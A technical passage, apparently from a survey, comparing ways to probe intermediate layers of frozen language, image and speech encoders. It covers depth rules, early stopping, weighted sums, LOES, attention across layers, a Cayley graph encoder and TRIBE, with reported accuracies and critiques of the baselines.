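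For language models, the rule is to read the second normalisation at 60 per cent of the depth. The table shows the accuracy from the stream after the last block, which is the usual choice, and the points gained over it by the rule and by the best reading point.

| Model | Last layer's stream (%) | Gain from the rule | Gain from the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
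| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The rule raises the score by 2.0 to 3.5 points, whereas using the stream leaving the same block changes it by −1.1 to +1.3. On average, the rule achieves 86 per cent of the gain from the best point, while using the test scores to choose the best layer of the stream for each model achieves only 39 per cent. With the rule, Gemma 3 12B averaged 64.2 per cent on these tasks, close to the 64.4 per cent for EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model that Google built from Gemma 3.

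Using the stream at 60 per cent depth changed the average score little, but the effects on some tasks were large, in both directions. Averaged over the nine models, scores rose 8.9 points on a Polish sentiment test and 6.1 on Bulgarian shop reviews, but fell 4.7 on classifying tweets by topic and 5.4 on Italian legal cases. Using the second normalisation at the same depth kept the sentiment gains and avoided most of the losses, though scores still fell 2.7 points on Korean sarcasm detection and 2.2 on the tweets.

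It is unclear why the normalised copy does better. One likely reason is that normalisation brings the tokens' vectors to similar lengths before pooling, so a few tokens with huge values can't dominate the average. The way the probe is fitted may also matter. Odonnat and colleagues standardised every component before fitting in the image experiments. The text benchmark's protocol, as they describe it, does not standardise them and stops the fit after 100 iterations, so badly scaled features may do worse than they should. Repeating the text experiments with standardised features would show how much of the gain remains.

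### Why "use the middle layer" is incomplete

For image encoders, Odonnat and colleagues used a fixed rule of reading the activation in the last block rather than a layer in the middle of the network. This improved on the last layer's residual stream in 63.7 per cent of 270 combinations of model and dataset. It recovered 42 per cent of the gain from reading the best point, compared with 32 per cent for the best layer of the residual stream.

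This rule is less reliable than the one for text. It lowered average accuracy from 61.8 to 55.2 per cent in ViT-B, the smallest supervised encoder, because the activation is good in earlier blocks but much worse in the last. Three of the four DINOv3 models also did slightly worse with the rule. Choosing the activation's best layer for each case raises recovery to 78 per cent, so depth still matters after the reading point is fixed.

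The activation has four times as many numbers as the stream in ViT-B, which would give any linear probe more features to use. To test whether length explains the gain, Odonnat and colleagues took one encoder from each of the four families and probed the output of the first linear map in its last block, which is as long as the activation. In all four encoders, this output scored below the stream, while the activation scored above the stream.

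These results weaken the rule "use the middle layer", because the gain also depends on which vector is read within a block. In the same block of a language model, one reading point can beat the last layer by three points while another gains almost nothing. Most earlier sweeps read only the stream, so they show where the stream is easiest to use, and other vectors in the same blocks may peak at other depths. Depth still matters for text, because among the normalised copies the middle of the network beat the end in all nine models.

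Both rules were also chosen after seeing the results. Odonnat and colleagues got the 60 per cent figure by averaging the best depths of nine models, then measured the gain on the same nine models. The bias is probably small for text, since the best depths all fell between 50 and 70 per cent and they used one rule for every model. But the study tested only classification with linear probes and included no speech or video encoders.

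### Stopping early

Choosing an intermediate layer also saves computation, because the blocks above it don't need to run. Reading layer 6 of a 12-block encoder skips half the blocks. Reading layer 14 of Gemma 4 E4B skips 28 of 42 blocks and also gives better features on the action tests. The saving is a smaller share of the whole pipeline's computation, because speech encoders still have to run their convolutional layers and multimodal models still have to run their separate image encoders.

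Odonnat and colleagues count blocks from zero and round down, so for the 32 blocks of Llama 3 8B their text rule picks block 18 (0.6 × 31 = 18.6), which is the nineteenth block. The network has to run the first 18 blocks and the attention part of the nineteenth, and can skip the last 13 entirely. The image rule saves almost no computation because it needs the last block.

In several speech studies, early layers worked about as well as later ones or better, and they take less compute. Elabid and Arar point out that the best WavLM Base layers for detecting fake speech were between 3 and 6 in every condition they tested, so the upper half can be removed. They cite El Kheir and colleagues, who kept only the first 4 to 6 layers of small encoders and the first 10 to 12 of large ones, and got about the same error with at most half the weights. *Selection of Layers from Self-supervised Learning Models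 for Predicting Mean-Opinion-Score of Speech* (2025) predicts the average rating listeners would give a recording's sound quality, and features from early layers matched or beat those from the last layer.

Compute savings can be even larger for text. In 22 per cent of the evaluations in *Reading Between the Layers*, the SGI score placed the cut-off within the first fifth of the network. Removing the remaining 80 per cent of the layers reduced the encoder's compute to about a fifth and improved the probe's score.

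When scores don't show which layer is best, needing less computation can also be a reason to choose one. In Hurt and Yang's tests on clean audio, scores across four random seeds showed no clear difference among layers 9 to 12 of XEUS. Layer 9 needs the least computation of the four because it skips 10 of the 19 blocks, compared with seven for layer 12.

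## Combining several layers

A user can give the probe several layers instead of one. The network then has to run up to the highest of them, so stopping early saves less computation. The probe may also have more parameters, so a higher score does not by itself show that the extra layers contain new information.

### The learned weighted sum

The simplest method is a learned weighted sum, like the one Tenney and colleagues used to probe BERT. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, trace it to ELMo, whose makers used separate weights for each task in 2018. It later became the usual approach in SUPERB, a benchmark for speech encoders, and Miron and colleagues borrowed it for animal sound. The formula is

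h = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, with α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σ exp(w_k),

where h_ℓ is the vector from layer ℓ and w_ℓ is one learned number for that layer. As before, the weights are positive and add up to 1. If every w_ℓ starts at zero, the sum starts as a plain average. It is as long as a single layer's vector, so for a 12-layer encoder the method adds only 12 trainable numbers.

In Pasad and colleagues' speech tests, the weights learned for a sum of layers were only a rough guide to which layers were useful. One reason for caution in reading these weights is that a layer's contribution to the sum depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its weight. If layer 3 has vectors of length 10 and layer 9 has vectors of length 100, equal weights make layer 9's contribution ten times as large. Neighbouring layers also hold overlapping information, so different weights can produce the same sum. If layers 7 and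 8 held identical vectors, weights of 0.6 and 0 would give the same sum as weights of 0.3 and 0.3, and training could arrive at either.

The residual stream adds another complication. Each layer equals the input vector h_0 plus all the updates so far, u_1 to u_ℓ. Substituting this into the weighted sum gives

h = h_0 + Σ A_k u_k, with A_k = α_k + α_(k+1) + … + α_L.

So the update from block k counts with the combined weight of layer k and every layer above it. Weight on layer 12 is also weight on the updates from blocks 1 to 11, and an early update always counts at least as much as a later one. With equal weights in a 12-block network, the first update counts in full and the last counts one twelfth. To isolate what block 6 added, the sum would have to subtract layer 5 from layer 6, which positive weights don't allow. (In networks like BERT, which rescale the stream after each addition, this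 holds only roughly.)

In practice the weights often barely move from their starting values. Miron and colleagues read about ten layers per encoder, so equal weights would be 0.10, and most of the learned weights were between 0.07 and 0.12. One of the largest was 0.18, on the tenth layer, when encoders trained on labelled animal sounds had to classify birds. The weights may stay nearly equal because useful information is spread over all the layers, or because training is slow. The optimiser they used changes each w by roughly the learning rate, 0.0001, at every step. For one layer of ten to get half the total weight, its w must exceed the others by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Even if every step pushed that layer's w up and the rest down, this would take about 11,000 steps, which small datasets may not reach in 50 passes.

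The weighted sum doesn't reliably improve scores either. Ulanovski and colleagues tested it on five text classification tasks with four language models. It did worse than the last layer in 11 of the 20 combinations and worse than the best single layer in all 20. Pasad and colleagues had also found that the best single layer usually beat the weighted sum for speech transcription.

### How LOES chooses layers

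Concatenation joins the vectors from several layers end to end without mixing them. If three vectors of 768 numbers become one vector of 2,304, a classifier can use component 5 of layer 3 and ignore component 5 of layer 9. Joining every layer of a deep network gives very long vectors, so LOES, the selection method in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, picks only three or four layers. It uses the closed-form ridge regression described earlier on a labelled sample of the training data (20 per cent in most experiments). X_ℓ is the table of vectors from layer ℓ, and Y is the table of labels.

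1. Fit a ridge probe to each layer alone. Choose the layer with the lowest squared error after adding a penalty for vectors that spread unevenly.
2. From every remaining layer, subtract whatever the chosen layers can already predict.
3. Fit a ridge probe from what is left of each layer to the remaining error, R = Y − Ŷ, where Ŷ is the running prediction of the labels.
4. Score each layer and add the one with the lowest score.
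5. Fit a probe from the new layer's original vectors to the labels, add its predictions to Ŷ, and return to step 2 until there are three or four layers.

Step 2 is also a ridge regression, but the chosen layers, joined in a table X_S, predict the candidate's vectors instead of the labels:

X̃_ℓ = X_ℓ − X_S (X_SᵀX_S + εI)⁻¹ X_SᵀX_ℓ.

The part after the minus sign is the prediction, and ε is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. If a candidate is nearly a copy of a chosen layer, almost nothing remains after the subtraction, so adding it can't reduce the error much.

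The score in step 4 is

Score(ℓ) = error + α(1 − Iso) + γ·Red − η·Tri.

Iso measures the layer's isotropy as the mean of the variances along its principal directions, divided by their standard deviation. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.60, and variances of 40, 20, 20 and 20 give 2.89. Red uses a measure related to CKA to show how closely the layer's original vectors align with those of the most similar chosen layer. Tri is the average area of the triangles between the class averages, which is larger when the classes lie apart in several directions rather than along one line. The usual settings are α = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

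In step 5, LOES fits each new probe to the full labels rather than the remaining error, then adds up the predictions. This can make the error larger. For example, if the correct value is 1 and the first layer predicts 0.8, the error is 0.2. If the second layer predicts 0.7 on its own, the total becomes 1.5 and the error becomes −0.5. From the third layer on, "remaining error" therefore only loosely describes what LOES fits.

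MTOP is a test that sorts messages to a digital assistant by topic. With the other three terms in the score set to zero, four layers of ModernBERT reached 90.9 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 81.4 per cent for the last layer. The full score raised this to 96.0 per cent. Adding back isotropy alone, at half its usual weight, gave 95.9 per cent, with only 64 labelled examples for choosing the layers. Isotropy, which can be measured without labels, therefore supplied about a third of the gain over the last layer.

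### Gains from LOES and from simpler baselines

In the main results, LOES raised ModernBERT's accuracy on MTOP from 78.07 per cent with the last layer alone to 94.48 per cent. For frozen wav2vec 2.0 on recognising emotion in acted speech, it raised accuracy from 37.84 to 69.06 per cent.

Joining layers gives the probe more weights as well as input from more depths. A linear classifier with ten classes has 7,690 weights on one layer of 768 numbers, counting one constant per class, and 23,050 on three layers. A probe on the last four layers joined together is a fair control for one on four layers chosen by LOES, because the two are the same size. The table gives results for ModernBERT on MTOP and on a second test that sorts requests by scenario.

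| Layers given to the probe | MTOP (%) | Scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 78.07 | 62.84 |
| Last four | 79.23 | 63.35 |
| Four at random | 93.88 | 77.47 |
| All 22, with a learned projection for each | 93.91 | 77.51 |
| Four with the best individual probes | 94.55 | 78.81 |
| Four chosen by LOES | 94.48 | 78.51 |

A bigger probe on the top layers adds about a point, so probe size explains little of the gain here. But four random layers come within about a point of LOES on both tests, because ModernBERT's last layers are poor for these tasks and almost any random choice includes a lower layer (the chance of drawing exactly the last four is 1 in 7,315). In a separate sweep of MTOP, the fourth layer from the bottom scored 92.5 per cent on its own, compared with 81.4 for the last layer and 95.8 for four layers. Most of the gain therefore came from using an earlier layer instead of the last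 one, and a smaller part from combining layers. The last-layer score for MTOP varies between 78.1 and 81.4 per cent across the study's tables, a bigger difference than the one between LOES and random layers.

The clear advantage of LOES is faster selection. Selection took 5 seconds, compared with 14 minutes for training a probe on each layer for five passes through the data. However, this was a slow way to train probes, and ridge regression on single layers would also be quick.

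Probe size matters more in BERT Large. Averaged over seven text tasks, the last layer scored 67.6 per cent, the last four layers 70.1 and LOES 73.3. The last four layers, a control with the same probe size as LOES, achieved nearly half of its gain over the last layer. In a multilingual version of ModernBERT, joining the last three layers did worse than using the last layer alone in all ten languages tested. LOES gained 7.9 points over the last layer in Urdu, 1.4 in English and nothing in Japanese.

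The study reports no single middle layer as a baseline for the wav2vec 2.0 result. One of the four layers LOES picked might do nearly as well alone, because the four are next to one another in the middle of the network and two layers already reached 68.97 per cent.

DINOv2's last layer is a stronger baseline when the encoder is fine-tuned. On identifying car models with the encoder frozen, the last layer reached 49.4 per cent accuracy, the last three layers 50.1 and LOES 60.1. With fine-tuning, the last layer reached 76.8, a learned weighted sum 78.0, the last three layers 79.3 and LOES 81.9. Adding a training loss that keeps the class averages apart and the variance evenly spread raised LOES to 82.7. LOES's lead over the last layer fell from 10.7 points with the encoder frozen to 5.1 with fine-tuning alone, perhaps because fine-tuning can move useful features to the last layer.

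LOES makes its choices one layer at a time and can't undo an early mistake. To see how much this costs, the study trained a probe on all 220 sets of three layers in BERT Base:

| Task | Last layer (%) | LOES (%) | Best of 220 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOP | 95.51 | 96.67 | 97.83 |
| Emotion in text | 68.40 | 69.39 | 71.08 |

LOES scored 1.2 points below the best set of layers on MTOP and 1.7 points below it on emotion. The possible gain was small, and LOES achieved only half of it on MTOP and 37 per cent on emotion. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the best set's score is the highest of 220 test scores and so is partly luck.

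The last layer alone is sometimes enough, but LOES with three layers was significantly better in 37 of 42 cases across six image encoders and seven datasets. With DeiT, which learned from ImageNet labels, LOES was consistently worse by about 0.2 points on a subset of ImageNet and on dog breeds. Gains on pixel-by-pixel labelling ranged from 0.01 to 3.1 points. On detecting misleading posts from their image and text, a simple weighted sum of CLIP's layers beat LOES by 1.1 points.

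Adding a layer can also hurt performance on individual tasks. *Composing General Audio Representation by Fusing Multilayer Features of a Pre-trained Model* joined one middle and one late layer in each of three networks. This raised each network's average score over nine sound tasks, by 4.3 to 24.1 points, but made all three worse at recognising music genres. The transformer gives the cleanest comparison because its baseline was its last layer, which was also one of the two layers joined. Adding layer 5 to layer 12 raised its average by 4.3 points but lowered its genre accuracy by 1.4. The 24.1-point gain came from an older convolutional network, where the method also changed how the features were pooled.

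### Attention over all the layers

Attention can weight layers differently for each input, whereas a weighted sum uses the same weights for all of them. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, applied attention across the layers of nine image transformers from the CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised ViT families. They took two vectors from every layer, the summary token and the average of the image patches, which makes 24 vectors for a 12-block network. A learned query then determines how much of each vector to use, as in the attentive probes described earlier, except that the tokens come from different layers instead of different places in the image.

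They measured gains in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, over a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. The gains below are averaged over the models and 20 datasets.

| Vectors given to the probe | Type of probe | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer: summary and average | linear | 1.3 |
| Last layer: summary and average | attentive | 1.8 |
| All layers: summary and average | linear | 3.8 |
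| Last layer: every token | attentive | 5.3 |
| All layers: summary and average | attentive | 5.5 |

The second and last rows use the same kind of probe, so the extra layers add about 3.7 points. But a probe that uses every patch of the last layer gains almost as much without the other layers. Much of the information that seems to be missing from the last layer may instead have been lost in pooling.

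The two best methods do well on different datasets. Reading every patch worked better for house numbers in photographs (a gain of 30.3 points, against 27.3 for combining all layers), traffic signs (18.0 against 13.5) and car models (9.0 against 6.4), where small details matter. Combining layers worked better for facial expressions, satellite images and eye scans, and its gains were more consistent, averaging above zero on all 20 datasets. Ciernik and colleagues got even better results in initial experiments that combined the two methods.

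On ordinary photographs, the last layer was already enough. Its summary token scored 99.3 per cent on STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, and attention over all layers added only 0.04 points. On breeds of cats and dogs, attention over all layers added 0.3 points, while joining all the layers for a linear probe lowered the score by 2.0. The attentive probe can overfit too. On slides of lymph-node tissue it gained 2.9 points, while the linear probe on the same layers gained 5.3. Ciernik and colleagues ran each experiment once, after finding that random seeds made little difference.

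The most extreme probe sizes are in Miron and colleagues' study of animal sound, where fine-tuning the whole encoder did better than probing all its layers. One encoder, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network with 5.3 million weights. Its layers differ in shape, so combining them requires adapters. The attentive probe for EfficientNet had 41 million weights when it used all layers and 105 million when it used only the last, about 8 and 20 times as many as the encoder.

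### A graph of layers in language models

Ulanovski and colleagues treat the layers of a frozen language model as points in a graph. Each point starts with the average of its layer's token vectors. In each round, functions learned for the task update every point's vector using the vectors of the points connected to it. They then average or add the final vectors to get one representation of the text.

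Connecting every pair of layers would work but requires many connections. The preferred design, the Cayley-Encoder, connects each point to four others in a pattern from group theory that keeps any two points only a few steps apart. These patterns come only in certain sizes, including 6, 24 and 48 points. Gemma 2 2B has 27 states, counting the input to the first block, so it needs the 48-point version, in which 21 points hold no state and only pass messages on.

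They trained it on five MTEB classification tasks with each of four models: Pythia 410M, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The averages over all 20 task-model combinations show where the gains come from.

| Method | Layers used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1 | 55.2 |
| Learned weighted sum | all | 56.0 |
| Best single layer | 1 | 62.7 |
| Small neural network on the last layer | 1 | 79.8 |
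| Attention over layers, with a query from the last | all | 82.8 |
| Graph with every pair connected | all | 87.7 |
| Cayley-Encoder | all | 87.9 |

The Cayley-Encoder beats the last layer by 33 points on average. A small neural network on the last layer alone gains 25 of those points, so most of the improvement needs only a stronger probe. The remaining 8 points may come from the extra layers, the larger number of trainable weights, or both. A small neural network on the best single layer would help separate these effects, but Ulanovski and colleagues didn't include one.

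Pooling also affects accuracy here. When the graph for Gemma 2 2B had a point for every token at every layer, accuracy on recognising emotions rose from 69.6 to 89.7 per cent. Accuracy on the other tasks changed little, apart from a 3-point gain on the sentiment of poems.

For judging whether two sentences mean the same, the small network on the last layer gave no consistent benefit, and the Cayley-Encoder had the highest score in 20 of 32 comparisons. Ulanovski and colleagues trained the methods on general sentence pairs and applied them unchanged to biomedical sentences. There, the best single layer beat every trained combination for all four language models, and in Pythia it beat the Cayley-Encoder by 18 points. A trained combination can fit its training data too closely to work well on a different subject, though the best single layer also had an advantage because it was chosen by searching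 all the layers.

The method adds at most 0.1 per cent to the language model's weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is up to 8 million, compared with about 315,000 for a linear classifier with 77 classes on one layer of Llama 3 8B. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights, needed 6 to 12 times more at its largest setting. At least one of the two graph methods beat LoRA in 13 of 15 classification tests. In the other two, both on emotion, LoRA led by 16 points with Pythia and 19 with Llama.

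Ulanovski and colleagues also tested whether each layer's position in the graph matters. They shuffled the layers among the points of a trained graph ten times, and accuracy had a standard deviation below 2 points across the shuffles on every task. Giving the graph each layer's depth as an input usually made it perform worse. An attribution method gave all layers roughly equal importance. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining information across layers and not from particular depths. But the graph applies the same functions to every point, so it can do little to favour a layer by position. Layers could also be equally important within the graph and still differ greatly when probed one at a time.

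### TRIBE and several depths of three models

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, combine layers across modalities as well as depths. TRIBE predicts functional MRI recordings of people watching films and television. Three frozen networks process each film: Llama 3.2 3B reads the transcript, a speech encoder called Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 takes the sound, and the giant version of V-JEPA 2 takes the picture.

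For each of its three networks, TRIBE divides the layers into bands of relative depth and averages the layers within each band. It then concatenates these averages and maps them to 1,024 numbers. The three results form a vector of 3,072 numbers for every half-second of film. A trainable transformer with eight blocks combines these vectors over time and predicts the activity of 1,000 brain regions.

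The bands are meant to keep both low-level and high-level information, but the default boundaries are 0.5, 0.75 and 1 of the network's depth. The standard version therefore leaves out the lower half of every network. In speech encoders, probes recover absolute pitch most easily from that half.

TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 competition against 262 other teams. Its predictions of brain activity for unfamiliar films had an average correlation of 0.215 with the measured activity, compared with 0.210 for the runner-up. On held-out recordings closer to its training data, the correlation was 0.31 with all three modalities, 0.30 with text and video, and between 0.22 and 0.25 with any one modality. Removing the transformer lowered the 0.31 to 0.23, and training separately for each person lowered it to 0.29. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no ablation of the layers, so it is unknown how much the depth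 bands contributed to these scores.

In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained TRIBE v2 on 25 people and tested it on 695 others. The model keeps the same bands and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface and 8,800 below it. It beat a linear model that used the same features on all the training datasets, but again no experiment changes only the layers.

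The first version's competition entry could supply much of the missing evidence. It combines 1,000 models with randomly chosen settings, including four ways of dividing the layers. One of these covers the full depth in five bands. Grouping the models by how they divide the layers and comparing their validation scores would show whether the lower layers help, without any new training.
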